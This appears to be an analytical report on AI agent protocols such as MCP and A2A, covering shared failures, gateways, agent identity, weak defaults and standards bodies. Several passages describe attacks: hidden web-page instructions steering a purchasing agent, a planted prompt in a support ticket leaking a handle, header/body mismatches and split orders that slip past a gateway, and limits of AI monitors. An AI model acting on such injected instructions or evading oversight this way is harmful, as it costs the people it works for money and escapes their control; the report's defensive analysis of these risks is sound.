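An outage at a single company can stop agents whose models, code and protocols have nothing in common. On November 18, 2025, Cloudflare, which delivers traffic for about a fifth of all websites, had serious failures across its network for roughly three hours. Many people couldn't reach ChatGPT or Claude, although the models were working. According to Cloudflare, a file used to detect bots had grown too large for the software that read it, and the company had sent it to its machines worldwide. A restaurant that kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT could have lost access to both.

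The share of websites shows how far such an outage can spread, but not how many agents it stops, because some agents connect to a model through another route and others can wait a few hours without harm.

Agents also depend on a few model providers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insuring AI agents, puts the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80% and notes that a flaw at one of them could quickly reach every application built on its models. Each provider offers several families of models with different weaknesses, which limits the damage from a flaw in one family but helps less if the provider's whole service is down. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes dependence on a few cloud and model providers as a single point of failure.

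### What a different protocol could change

A company that is worried about shared failures could move some of its agents to a different protocol. How much this would help depends on what else the agents share:

| What agents share | Would a different protocol help? |
|---|---|
| An unsafe or confusing rule in the specification | Yes, if the other specification doesn't have it |
| An error in an SDK | Yes, but a different SDK for the same protocol might be enough |
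| Developers' or coding agents' habits | Only if the new protocol makes the mistake harder to make |
| The model's errors and preferences | Mostly no |
| The information agents act on | Only if the new protocol adds something useful, such as remaining capacity |
| A cloud host or model provider | No |

Models from different providers still have a lot in common. Ghanem lists six things that AI systems can share, including training data, model ancestry, software tools and the way they check their work. Switching providers changes the training procedure and sometimes the model's ancestry, but the new model may well have learned from much of the same public data. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) treats company names and model architectures as weak evidence that two models are independent.

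None of these studies compares protocols. Knight and Leveson, and later Ron and colleagues, gave every programmer or coding agent the same specification, so they couldn't measure how much a second specification would help. The studies of model errors mostly used test questions, which don't require MCP or A2A. In the freight market, all the agents received information in the same form and followed the same rules. The results show that failures and choices can be strongly correlated for reasons other than a protocol, but they can't be combined to estimate how much a shared protocol contributes.

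How much a second protocol would help depends heavily on that share. The restaurant's two ordering agents from earlier are each down one day in 100. If 30% of each agent's failures come from a shared model and 10% from a shared SDK, both agents will be down on about one day in 250. Moving one of them to a protocol with its own equally reliable SDK would reduce their joint failures by about a quarter. If the SDK caused 30% and the model 10%, the same move would reduce joint failures by almost three quarters.

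Researchers could measure this by giving the same tasks to pairs of agents that share both a model and a protocol, only a model, only a protocol, or neither. They could use a measure that Ghanem proposes for a related problem, in which one AI system writes code and another checks it. The measure is the observed rate of joint failure divided by the rate expected if the two systems failed independently, so a result of 1 means that they fail independently. The pairs should also include agents on separate hosts, because otherwise an outage at a shared host could look like a fault in the model or the protocol.

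## What would common protocols do for oversight?

If every vendor's agents call tools in the same format, one program can record all the calls and hold the risky ones until a person approves them. A common form of identification could also connect each call to somebody responsible for it. MCP and A2A allow this kind of oversight but require very little of it. A company that moves half its agents to a second protocol to reduce joint failures also gives its security staff a second set of messages to monitor.

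### A purchase under supervision

Suppose the restaurant sends its agents' messages through a gateway, a program that inspects each request before passing it on. The kitchen agent is allowed to spend up to $100 without approval. It checks the stock, gets a quote from the supplier's agent and orders ten pounds of salmon at $12 a pound. The order costs $120, so the manager has to approve it.

| Step | Gateway's log | Identity check | Approval request |
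|---|---|---|---|
| The agent checks the stock | The tool, the inputs and the answer, "3 lb" | Which agent asked | None |
| It gets a quote | The request and the price | Whose agent gave the quote | None |
| It places the order | The tool, the quantity and the price | Whether this agent may buy for the restaurant | Shows the manager the supplier, quantity and price |
| The supplier's agent hires a courier's agent | Nothing, unless the supplier's agent reports it | Nothing about the courier | None |

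Without a shared format, the gateway's developers would have to write code to interpret each vendor's calls. Model Context Protocol explains that, in the current version of MCP, requests sent over the web must now name the method and the tool in their HTTP headers, the labels that precede a message's contents. A gateway can therefore block `place_order` without reading any further. But those two headers don't include the quantity, so a gateway that reads only them can't distinguish an order for 10 pounds from one for 200.

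The same version changed how a tool requests approval. The server returns a request for input, and the client repeats the call with the person's answer attached. Any copy of the server can then continue the work, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, so no connection has to stay open while the manager decides. The database company Supabase plans to use this to have users confirm the cost of a new project or approve a query that would delete data. However, whoever runs the server chooses whether it requests approval, and a supplier has little reason to discourage a sale. The restaurant should therefore have its own approval step in the gateway or the host.

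A gateway also misses activity that bypasses it. An agent can use an MCP server on the same computer without sending anything over the network, or order through a supplier's website without using MCP.

### Identifiers for agents

The supplier needs a way to recognize the restaurant's agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) points out that a local identifier has meaning only within the system that issued it, so the supplier can't use the restaurant's internal name for the agent.

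*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session or one running agent. Two instances of the same model can behave very differently if they have different instructions or if an attacker has hijacked one. Each ID would contain a unique identifier and could link to safety documentation, past incidents and the IDs of related agents, such as any that the instance created.

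In one scenario from Chan and colleagues, a user tells an agent to make scam calls, and the agent starts several sub-agents at different AI companies. The telephone service records each sub-agent's ID with its calls. When victims complain, the police follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably do this by tracing internet addresses, though more slowly. A scammer could also use agents without IDs, unless the telephone service refused to serve such agents.

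IDs can mislead if they are easy to fake. An attacker might alter an ID in transit, forge one in somebody else's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encryption and digital signatures can prevent the first two attacks, but preventing the third requires a verifiable link between the ID and what the agent sends. A user could still lend a secure ID to someone else. Chan and colleagues recommended only limited trials, mainly for large payments and for agents that contact people. They thought agents without IDs should still have access to services, perhaps with a limit on how many requests they could make.

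*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes connecting an agent to a legally responsible person or company, much as a license plate connects a car to its owner. People dealing with the agent wouldn't have to see the name, because an intermediary could hold it and release it only when necessary, for example in a lawsuit. The paper also proposes a separate channel for agents' traffic, which a service could close if an attack were spreading.

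They also proposed systems for reporting incidents and for undoing an agent's actions. A restaurant could cancel an order its agent placed by mistake, for example. But the supplier might object if cancellations became common, and users might supervise their agents less carefully if mistakes could be undone.

Oversight depends on convergence most for identity, because an ID is useful only if other companies recognize it. A company can benefit from approval steps and cancellations even if no other company adopts them.

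An ID can also include a certificate, such as an auditor's statement that a person regularly reviews the agent's actions. Chan and colleagues warn that certifiers may not do their job. TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often didn't check them, and one study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

Since then, several groups have built or described identity systems for agents:

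- *AICID* (2026) presents a working prototype for AI systems that do scientific research. Each gets a permanent identifier and a public profile, and its record names the underlying model and the human operator.
- Palo Alto Networks, a security company, launched a commercial platform called Idira in May 2026. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), it gives an agent credentials for a single task and revokes them when the task ends. A thief who stole the kitchen agent's credentials after the salmon order couldn't use them to place another.
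- *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a national identity layer for China, in which people verify their identity once and then link each agent to it separately. Sub-agents that share a parent agent's MCP server inherit its link.

Inherited links save work, but they may not show which sub-agent placed an order. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends IDs that can tell apart even otherwise identical sub-agents.

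*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace an agent without registering it in advance. An investigator puts distinctive wording where the agent will read it, and the company that provides the agent then searches its records for that wording. Simple versions worked almost perfectly when the owner wasn't trying to hide. Versions based on meaning instead of exact words still worked after paraphrasing. The method works without a common ID but requires the provider's cooperation, so it would be little help with an agent that runs entirely on its owner's computer.

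### What the protocols require today

In its May 2026 guidance, the NSA found that MCP leaves detailed logging requirements to developers, and that many programs log little or nothing. The protocol also doesn't define how to connect a session to an identity. Many programs ask users to approve an action, but a server that already has approval can often change what it does without asking again.

The NSA quotes MCP's documentation: "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level." Any protocol has this limit. A specification can require that a person confirm each purchase, but only the host's software can display the request, and no message can prove that the person read it.

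The Model Context Protocol (MCP) could still require more than it does. Its overview states that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but the same page gives such words their formal meaning only when they are in capital letters, and this "must" is in lower case. The detailed rules for tools only recommend that a person be able to refuse a call.

The July 2026 version of Model Context Protocol, which came out after the NSA's guidance, now documents a standard way to attach a tracking code to a request, so that investigators can match the gateway's record of an order with the server's. It also recommends that clients identify themselves in every request, but the identification is just the software's name and version, which any other program could copy.

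The new version also began to phase out MCP's logging feature, through which servers send log messages to clients. Model Context Protocol's *2577 deprecate roots sampling and logging* argues that general-purpose logging tools are more mature and better suited. That is probably right, and using the same tools for agents and ordinary software makes their records easier to combine. But each developer still decides whether to keep any records.

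The NSA recommends logging every tool call with its exact inputs, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result to reveal later changes to it. Kube Agentic Networking's *0033 Observability*, a proposal for agents that run on the Kubernetes server software, would also pass along an identifier for the user who delegated authority to the agent. For the salmon order, these records would show who authorized the agent and what it bought.

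A2A reveals less, because the restaurant sees only what the supplier's agent returns. A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* recommends tracing requests across systems but doesn't require it. Xiong and colleagues argue that this secrecy makes it harder to verify work and decide who is liable, and that companies will need better audit trails than A2A guarantees. If the supplier's agent marks the order "completed" and no fish arrives, the restaurant can use its log to prove what the agent reported, but not to find out what went wrong.

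The supplier may have a more detailed log, but the restaurant would have to trust that nobody had changed it. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) describes a possible solution called cMCP, which runs a gateway inside a protected part of a computer's processor, where even the computer's operator can't read or alter the program. The gateway signs a record of which tools the agent called and which rules it applied, and outsiders can check the signature.

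This evidence has limits too. The record covers what passed through the gateway but not what the supplier's tool did afterwards. Siddique also notes that researchers with physical access to such machines have extracted the signing keys using equipment that cost less than $1,000.

### The risks of a single gateway or identity provider

A single gateway is easier to inspect than 20 agents with separate controls, and its operator can fix a bad rule for all of them at once. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a draft specification, also includes a feature that compares a tool's current definition with an earlier one. This could catch some of the changes to tools that worried the NSA because users wouldn't notice them, though the NSA describes security proxies designed for MCP as limited and still maturing.

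But a gateway is also a shared component that can fail. Microsoft's design blocks requests when an error occurs, so if the gateway is down one day in 1,000, all 20 agents lose their tools that day, whatever models and SDKs they use. If the gateway let requests through instead, the agents could keep working, but an attacker could escape supervision by crashing it. The restaurant could compromise by allowing stock checks but blocking purchases during an outage.

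Sharing an identity provider involves the same trade-off as sharing an SDK. With several providers, a break-in at one of them is more likely but affects fewer restaurants, as long as each provider can vouch only for its own customers. If suppliers accepted any provider's word about any restaurant, an attacker who broke into one provider could impersonate every restaurant.

The information that makes oversight possible can also be misused. A gateway's log shows what a restaurant buys, from whom and at what price. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) considers several designs for identifiers, monitoring and logs that differ in how informative and intrusive they are. Chan and colleagues (2024) warn that businesses could use IDs to follow agents from one service to another, as they use cookies to follow people between websites. Governments could also force AI companies to reveal who uses a particular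 agent.

Whoever issues IDs can also exclude people. If every supplier required an ID and only large AI companies issued them, a restaurant that ran its own agent would have to switch to one of those companies' agents or lose access to its suppliers. Chan and colleagues suggest a service like Let's Encrypt, which automated the issuing of certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Even with such a service, suppliers might reject some honest users whose agents' records resembled those of fraudsters.

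Agents can share a format without sharing a gateway or identity provider. Each company can run its own gateway for MCP messages, and many providers can issue IDs in one format, just as many organizations issue website certificates. This seems better because it keeps most of the benefits for oversight without giving one operator control over everyone's agents. Control could still become more concentrated over time. Siddique warns that an open format tends to drift toward the needs of its largest implementer.

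### Harmful requests in the correct format

Hidden instructions on a web page could make the kitchen agent favor a dishonest fishmonger who charges twice the usual price. The order would have the right format and a genuine agent ID, and the manager would approve it because $120 is a normal amount to spend on fish. The restaurant would lose money even though every check worked. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, notes that traditional firewalls can't inspect the intent behind a message and that a model's safety filters can't monitor what happens after a tool call.

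An agent could also avoid the approval step by placing two orders for $60 each. A gateway that adds up each agent's spending would catch this, and linked IDs would let it include orders from sub-agents. But if the parts of a harmful plan pass through several companies' gateways, each company may have a record of only one harmless-looking step.

Another AI model could check the messages for suspicious ones. Suppose it checks 10,000 calls a day, of which one is harmful, and it catches 90% of harmful calls but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It would produce about 100 false alarms a day and usually one real one. Chan and colleagues (2025) warn that people may ignore alerts that come too often. The monitoring model might also miss the same things as the agent's model, since Goel and colleagues found that capable models tend to make similar mistakes.

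Common records are more useful after someone discovers the harm. If the manager learns that the fishmonger is dishonest, the restaurant can search its log for every order its agents placed with the fishmonger, whichever vendor built the agents. Other restaurants could search their own logs the same way to find out whether their agents had read the same web page.

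## Can an unsafe convention become permanent?

Much of the oversight that common protocols allow depends on steps that MCP and A2A leave optional, such as keeping logs and proving who sent a request. An optional safeguard can stay optional for decades, even after nearly everyone agrees it should be mandatory, as happened with email and telephone signaling. But browser makers managed to retire the early versions of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, because they could refuse to use them without losing much.

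### How a weak default lasts

A weak default often starts out reasonable. The first users of a network know each other, so its designers leave out a check that would slow everyone down. Strangers join later, and somebody adds the check as an option. By then many honest users have software that can't pass it, and anyone who requires the check has to turn those users away.

Suppose a supplier gets 100 genuine orders a day from restaurants' agents, 30 of them without a digital signature, and one forged order, also unsigned. Each genuine order earns $20 and the forged one costs $200. Refusing unsigned orders would save $200 but lose $600, so the supplier accepts them, and the restaurants have no reason to start signing. Refusing becomes profitable only when fewer than ten genuine orders a day are unsigned. This is a form of excess inertia, and it gets worse if somebody else, such as the restaurant,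 has to pay for the forged order, because the supplier then gains nothing by refusing it.

### Email

SMTP, the protocol that carries email between servers, dates from 1982, when the network had a few hundred computers. The sending server states who a message is from, and SMTP gives the receiver no way to check. Engineers later added three optional repairs:

- SPF (2006) lets the owner of a domain, such as a company's web address, list the servers that may send its mail.
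- DKIM (2007) adds a digital signature that the receiver can check against a key the domain publishes.
- DMARC (2012) checks that the verified domain matches the visible sender, and lets the domain's owner ask receivers to reject mail that fails.

Zakir Durumeric and colleagues found in 2015 that just under half of popular domains with mail servers used SPF, but only about 1% had a DMARC policy. Strict DMARC policies also caused problems for mailing lists, which resend members' messages from their own servers. Yahoo disrupted these lists in April 2014 when it asked receivers to reject mail that failed DMARC.

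The largest receivers eventually forced the change. From February 2024, Google required anyone sending 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail users to adopt all three repairs. Yahoo introduced similar rules at the same time, and Microsoft followed in 2025. Google reported that its users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages. A company that sends newsletters can't give up Gmail, so refusing to comply mostly hurt the senders. Even so, the requirement came 42 years after SMTP, and a sender can meet it by publishing a DMARC policy without asking receivers to act on messages that fail the check.

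### Telephone signaling

Telephone companies use Signalling System No. 7 (SS7) to connect calls, deliver text messages and find roaming phones. It became an international standard in 1980, when most operators were state monopolies or large regulated companies. An operator's equipment therefore acted on commands from any other operator without checking that the sender had a good reason to send them. Hundreds of operators now have access, and some have rented it to outsiders.

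In 2008 the researcher Tobias Engel showed how to use SS7 to locate a phone, and in 2014 he and Karsten Nohl separately demonstrated ways to intercept calls and texts. In Germany in 2017, criminals used the weakness to redirect texts containing bank codes and then emptied customers' accounts. The security company Positive Technologies reported in 2018 that about nine in ten of its test attempts to intercept texts had succeeded.

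Operators can install firewalls, but some harmful commands look just like the ones that make roaming work. The 4G replacement for SS7 kept much the same trust between operators. The 5G standards add stronger checks, but roughly a fifth of the world's mobile connections still used 2G or 3G in 2023, so operators have had to keep SS7 running. No operator is in Google's position, because one that refused foreign commands would cut off its own traveling customers. The companies that would have had to pay for the repair weren't the victims of the German thefts. In April 2025 the British regulator Ofcom banned operators from leasing out the addresses used to send SS7 commands, but the ban covers only Britain.

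### How browsers retired early TLS

TLS 1.0 came out in 1999 and version 1.1 in 2006. Both had known weaknesses, and version 1.2 came out in 2008. In October 2018, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla jointly announced that their browsers would drop the two old versions in early 2020. Google said only 0.5% of Chrome's encrypted connections still used them. The payment card industry had helped by requiring online shops to abandon TLS 1.0 by June 2018.

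The four companies made nearly all the browsers people used, so a website owner couldn't tell visitors to switch to another one. Because the companies acted together, none lost users to a rival that still supported the old versions. Mozilla disabled those versions in March 2020 but soon restored them, because some government websites with COVID-19 information still needed them. The main browsers finished removing the old versions that summer.

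The internet's standards body retired the old versions of TLS in March 2021, after the browsers had stopped using them. More than a quarter of the popular websites in a regular survey by SSL Labs still accepted TLS 1.0 in 2024, but this did little harm to people with current browsers, which no longer used it. A few widely used clients can therefore end an unsafe practice before every server drops it.

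### Agent conventions that could last

MCP's optional authentication most resembles email's weak default. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reports that the July revision "mandates OAuth 2.1", a standard for login and permission. But a June draft, which came after the release candidate, still included the sentence "Authorization is OPTIONAL for MCP implementations", and recommended its OAuth rules only to web servers that chose to support authorization. Requiring a login everywhere would be excessive, since a public weather service may not need one. A better rule would require logins for tools that spend money or reveal private data, but somebody would have to decide which tools those are.

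A second convention is that the model reads a tool's description as part of its instructions. Lane (2026), in *MCP Wrote Itself the Deprecation Policy It Has Not Written for You*, found descriptions on 58,937 of 61,097 MCP tools. Rewriting a description can change what every connected agent does, but ordinary compatibility tests won't detect the change because they check a message's structure, not its prose. Cloudflare now lets administrators rewrite the descriptions of tools they don't own. This convention is harder to replace than optional authentication, because agents can use unfamiliar tools only if their models can read what the tools do. Developers can still restrict what a model may do after reading a description.

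The official registry's lack of tool definitions looks easier to fix, since its maintainers could add a field for them, but getting publishers to fill it in would take longer. Lane found that 59.5% of 20,359 registered servers had published only one version, and that about 1.5% used the registry's existing label for outdated servers. Publishers can apply that label to a whole server but not to a single tool. The information the registry does record can also change with little warning. Kraishan found that 40.6% of the 8,900 servers with several versions had changed a description or destination while keeping the same identifiers.

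### The July 2026 revision of MCP

In July 2026, MCP's maintainers changed a part of the protocol that every client and server used. Before then, a client had to open with a handshake to agree with the server on a version and a set of features. A web server could also start a session and give the client an identifier to include in later requests. If a company ran the server on several machines, it had to give each machine access to the session or keep sending the client to the same machine.

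The revision removed the handshake and the sessions. Each request now includes the version and the client's capabilities, so any machine can answer it. A server that has to keep information between requests, such as a half-finished order, gives the client a label called a handle, and the model includes the handle in its next call. Model Context Protocol also added stricter login rules. Clients must tie stored credentials to the service that issued them, which addresses the kind of theft that the Python SDK flaw allowed.

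The four main SDKs supported the new version on the day of its release. The Agentic AI Foundation pointed out that several cloud platforms and application vendors had also adopted it by the end of the week, whereas such support often takes months for a standard. Adoption was fast partly because the maintainers had published a release candidate on May 21. On release day, Anthropic was still adding support to Claude products.

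At the same time, the maintainers adopted a policy for deprecating features, which means marking them for later removal while they still work. According to Model Context Protocol, earlier removals had followed no consistent rule. For example, the maintainers added a way to send requests in batches in March 2025 and removed it in the next version, three months later. Under the new policy, a feature must stay in the specification for at least 12 months after the release that deprecates it. The maintainers can shorten this to 90 days for an active security risk that nobody can fix in place.

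The July release newly deprecated four features, including MCP's own logging and an older way for clients to register with a login service. They can't be removed before July 28, 2027, so the release planned for March 2027 must keep them. After that date, the maintainers can remove them or leave them in place indefinitely. The deprecation policy came too late to protect sessions and the handshake. Zuplo, a company that sells software for managing web services, notes that the maintainers deleted both without deprecating them first. A similar change would now normally take at least a year.

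The policy cites the retirement of TLS 1.0 and 1.1 as a precedent, but it covers only the specification, and deleting a feature there doesn't switch it off in any server. The main SDKs must mark deprecated features and should warn developers who use them, but developers who write their own code may get no warning. The policy doesn't set how long an SDK must support old versions. If an SDK supported only the newest version, a developer who rarely updated could go straight from an SDK release without the warning to one without the feature. The project also has no shared usage data, so the maintainers can't check a figure like Chrome's 0.5% before they remove a feature.

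### New risks in the new version

Removing sessions ended attacks that rely on stealing a session identifier, but handles can cause similar trouble. Suppose a supplier's server labels two restaurants' unfinished orders 1042 and 1043. If the server doesn't check which restaurant a request comes from, the first restaurant's agent could change the second's order by adding one to its own handle. The internet company Akamai warned of this in an analysis of the release candidate. SecurityWeek reports that Akamai's concerns about predictable identifiers included access to another agent's data and actions on another customer's account.

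Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, adds that an attacker need not guess a handle. The handle is ordinary text in the model's conversation, so hidden instructions in a support ticket could cause the model to reveal it. Kale argues that the revision moves responsibility for security from the protocol to the developers of each server and application.

Akamai raised other problems, according to SC Media. The tool's name now appears in both the header and the body of a request, so a gateway could approve `check_inventory` in the header while the server carries out `place_order` from the body. The specification defines an error for such mismatches, but the server has to check for them. Attackers could also start resource-intensive tasks and abandon them, or put harmful scripts into the interactive pages that tools can now display.

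These are possible attacks on carelessly written servers, and Akamai, which sells security products, has an interest in publicizing them. A server can prevent the handle attack by checking on every request that the caller owns the order. But if many developers forget this check, the revision will replace one weak default with another. The 12-month policy would then slow the new default's removal, unless the danger was serious enough for the 90-day exception.

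### A2A's break with its past

A2A's developers broke compatibility too. Version 0.3, in July 2025, moved the agent card to a different address. Version 1.0, in March 2026, renamed the main commands and changed how a message indicates what each part contains. Ghumare writes that version 1.0 "broke every 0.3 parser", meaning every program that read the old messages.

The SDKs have a compatibility mode for version 0.3, so operators can upgrade gradually, but the SDKs didn't all reach version 1.0 together. The JavaScript SDK did so on July 22, four months after the specification, whereas MCP's main SDKs were ready on the first day. A2A probably had less to disrupt, since so few companies offer public agents. Even so, version 0.3 was still common in Lane's later count.

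Version 1.0 also specified how to sign an agent card, so that a client can detect if someone has changed the address in it. But signing is still optional, as DKIM was for email, and developers have to add the check to their own clients. A2A's developers could have required signatures in version 1.0, which already broke compatibility with existing software. Requiring them later will break compatibility again, and more agents will have to be updated.

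### How many servers still use the old protocol?

The best evidence on MCP comes from Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*. They picked 1,000 web addresses at random from eligible entries in the official registry and sent each one an old-style and a new-style opening request in October and again a month later.

| Response | October 24 | November 24 |
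|---|---|---|
| Old protocol only | 499 | 400 |
| Both protocols | 98 | 123 |
| New protocol only | 29 | 26 |
| Unclear, because the server required a login, was unreachable or gave no usable answer | 374 | 451 |

Among servers whose protocol could be identified, the share using only the old one fell from 80% to 73%, partly because some old servers had stopped responding. Of the 422 servers that used only the old protocol in October and whose protocol could still be identified in November, 27 had added the new one. Sixteen of those 27 were under a single domain. Seventeen of the 27 had required a login for the new-style request in October, so those 17 may already have supported the new protocol. Excluding every server that had blocked the new-style request leaves ten additions among 386 servers.

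Half of the old servers would add the new protocol in about ten months at the higher rate, or in more than two years at the lower one. One month of data is too little to tell which rate is closer to the true one. An earlier survey by Veerendra Sunkavalli, which Wang and colleagues cite, found the new protocol on only three of 188 servers in August, though the two samples differ too much for an exact comparison.

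In November, a client that supported only the old protocol could have connected to 95% of the servers that revealed a protocol, while a client that supported only the new one could have connected to 27%. Wang and colleagues therefore advise clients that want broad coverage to keep supporting the old handshake. This is sensible for each client, but it removes most of the pressure on servers to change. Servers have a similar reason to keep the old protocol because, according to Model Context Protocol, old clients cannot switch to the new one by themselves.

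### Fast updates or a long tail

An unsafe convention may not become permanent, because most developers rely on a few SDKs, which can change within a day. SMTP and SS7 had nothing comparable. MCP servers also seem to be actively developed. In Kraishan's census, half of the code repositories had changed within the previous 16 days. A server with only one version in the registry may still receive updates, because its owner can change the program behind the same address. Many neglected servers may disappear, as many of those in Padilla's scans did within days.

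However, a new SDK has no effect on a server until somebody installs it. Wang and colleagues cite a study of Python, a programming language whose third version broke compatibility with the second. About eight years later, 49 of 51 applications still worked with the old version. Neglected servers may also be the least safe. Kraishan's scanner flagged serious problems in 44% of servers that declared an outdated way of sending MCP messages over the web, compared with 12% of those that declared its replacement. Those figures include false alarms, but the gap is large.

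Both sides are partly right, because they describe different kinds of change. A new message format can spread while the old one keeps working, so SDKs that update quickly can coexist for years with a long tail of slow adopters. A mandatory safeguard works only if somebody refuses to connect to servers that lack it. The July revision is good evidence that MCP's maintainers can still change the format, but weaker evidence that they can make authentication compulsory, because they left it optional even in a release that broke compatibility.

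MCP's best protection against a weak default becoming permanent is that a few companies run the most popular assistants. If those companies all blocked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot from buying through servers without authentication, most sellers would have to add it, much as websites had to adopt newer versions of TLS. A2A has no obvious equivalent, because companies can delegate work to each other without going through any of these assistants.

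The assistants' owners would first need to know how much they would lose. The 73% in the November survey is a share of servers, while Chrome's 0.5% was a share of connections. Since a few MCP servers account for most downloads, the old protocol's share of tool calls could be far below 73% if those servers have upgraded. The companies could use their own records to measure that share and the share of calls that go to servers without authentication.

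## Can standards bodies reduce the risk?

The companies behind the most popular assistants could force sellers to adopt a safeguard, but first someone has to specify it and the companies have to agree on a date for adopting it. Standards bodies exist to help with both. Those working on agent protocols can't compel anyone to follow their rules, but they can make shared failures rarer and smaller, mostly through measures such as test suites and safer defaults.

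### Who writes the rules

Members fund the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) through fees that depend on their tier. At launch, the members of the top tier, Platinum, were Amazon, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the quarter to October 2026, the AAIF added seven Gold members, 33 Silver members and 18 Associates, many of which are universities, non-profits or public bodies. Its governing board controls the budget and decides which projects to admit, but each project decides what goes into its own specification.

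In MCP, that power belongs to a small group of maintainers who take part as individuals, and the lead maintainers can veto a change. A2A's founding rules gave seats on its steering committee to eight companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco. Leading MCP maintainers also work for companies with an interest in the outcome, so the difference is smaller than it sounds.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains TCP/IP and TLS, has no corporate members. Anyone can join its discussions, and its groups decide by rough consensus instead of formal votes. It took up agent protocols because so many competing designs had appeared, according to RIPE Labs. A March 2026 session only listed the existing efforts, according to the Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)*.

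In July, the IETF considered forming a working group called agentproto. Its supporters wanted a new layer beneath MCP and A2A to keep track of a shared task when it involves several companies or when a connection drops. IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) gives the results of several non-binding shows of hands:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 |
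| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 |
| Are you willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 |
| Are you willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 |

More than three times as many people offered to write or review the documents as to build the software. That is a bad sign, because OSI also had many authors and too little working code. The presenters came from Nokia, China Mobile, Huawei, Cisco and Alibaba, not from the companies that started MCP and A2A. One participant asked why the MCP and A2A communities would rebuild their protocols on an IETF layer when they already handled sessions at scale. Another pointed out that MCP was about to remove sessions, which happened five days later.

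Brian Trammell made a narrower and more promising suggestion. A2A already has an identifier that agents can share while they work towards the same goal, and he proposed that the IETF define exactly what such an identifier means. The session's chairs accepted that they could coordinate with MCP and A2A but not direct them. An MCP developer had proposed a change to the draft charter, so there was at least some interest in cooperating. The session ended without a charter, and the IETF director responsible for it asked participants to keep revising the draft.

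A separate group on discovery has an approved charter. Under IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), it will standardize how a client learns an agent's address, protocol and services, for example within a shop's network or between business partners. It won't cover searching the wider internet, ranking agents, managing their identities or judging whether to trust them. According to IETF notes (2026), the security engineer Eric Rescorla complained that the group had "no plan to solve anything difficult". That's fair, although a narrow task is easier to finish. The narrow scope leaves ranking, where a directory's owner has the most influence, to the companies that run directories.

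A third proposal would help most with oversight. IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* calls for a common format for audit records and a way to pass audit information from one system to the next. With these, an investigator could match a restaurant's log of a salmon order with the supplier's and see who had authorized each step. The IETF put the proposal on its November agenda with three use cases, one of them an ordinary user and another a company setting up cloud services. (A group called "atp" also had a session in November, but the IETF agenda shows that it works on Authenticated Transfer, the protocol behind the social network Bluesky, and not on the Agent Transport Protocol.)

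The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains many of the standards for web pages, has an AI Agent Protocol Community Group. Community groups can publish proposals but not official W3C standards. Chang (2025) reported that the group's members had discussed using A2A with OpenID Federation, an existing system for establishing trust between organizations.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) mostly writes voluntary guidance. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from February 2026, promises support for industry-led standards and open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The initiative began with consultations: a request for information on security, a concept paper on identity and authorization, and listening sessions from April. NIST has also joined AAIF, but only as an Associate.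 One of the initiative's stated aims is "cementing U.S. dominance", which could make NIST's proposals harder to accept at the IETF, where Huawei, China Mobile and Alibaba are doing much of the work on agents.

### Committees against markets

Farrell and Saloner's *Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (1988) compares two ways of reaching a common standard. In their model, two companies each prefer their own technology but would rather use the other's than be incompatible. In a market, either company can commit to its own technology at any time. If one commits first, the other follows, but if both commit at once, they are stuck with two standards. In a committee, neither commits until one gives way, so they may waste time but are much less likely to end up incompatible.

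Suppose each company gets 10 if both use its own protocol, 6 if both use the other's, and nothing if they use different ones. Each round of delay reduces the value of any later agreement by a tenth. Neither company can predict what the other will do, and if both give way at once, they toss a coin. A simplified version of the model, in which the committee can meet for as long as it likes, then gives these results:

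| | Market | Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a common standard | 70% | 100% |
| Average number of rounds | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| Average value to each company | 5.4 | 6.3 |

The committee takes more than twice as long but does better. A member that gives way immediately is sure of at least 6, however stubborn the other company is, and nobody has that guarantee in the market. Farrell and Saloner likewise found that committees outperformed markets, even after accounting for the value of speed. A mixed system, in which the companies negotiated but either could go ahead alone, did better still because one company's move could end a deadlock.

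Agent protocols have developed through something like this mixture. Anthropic and Google each published a protocol without waiting for a committee, other companies followed, and a foundation later took over. But the model assumes that both technologies are finished when the negotiations start. If a committee takes three years to agree on a protocol that changes every few months, it may standardize something developers have already dropped.

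The IETF took longer and longer to finish its standards between 1993 and 2003, while the internet was turning into a business. Timothy Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* (2012) used email addresses to estimate how much of each working group's discussion came from companies, and found that standards took longer where companies were more involved. Commercial involvement didn't cause the same delays in IETF documents that don't set standards, even though they go through much the same process, so harder technology and more bureaucracy don't explain the result very well. Standards probably took longer because companies had more to gain or lose from their details.

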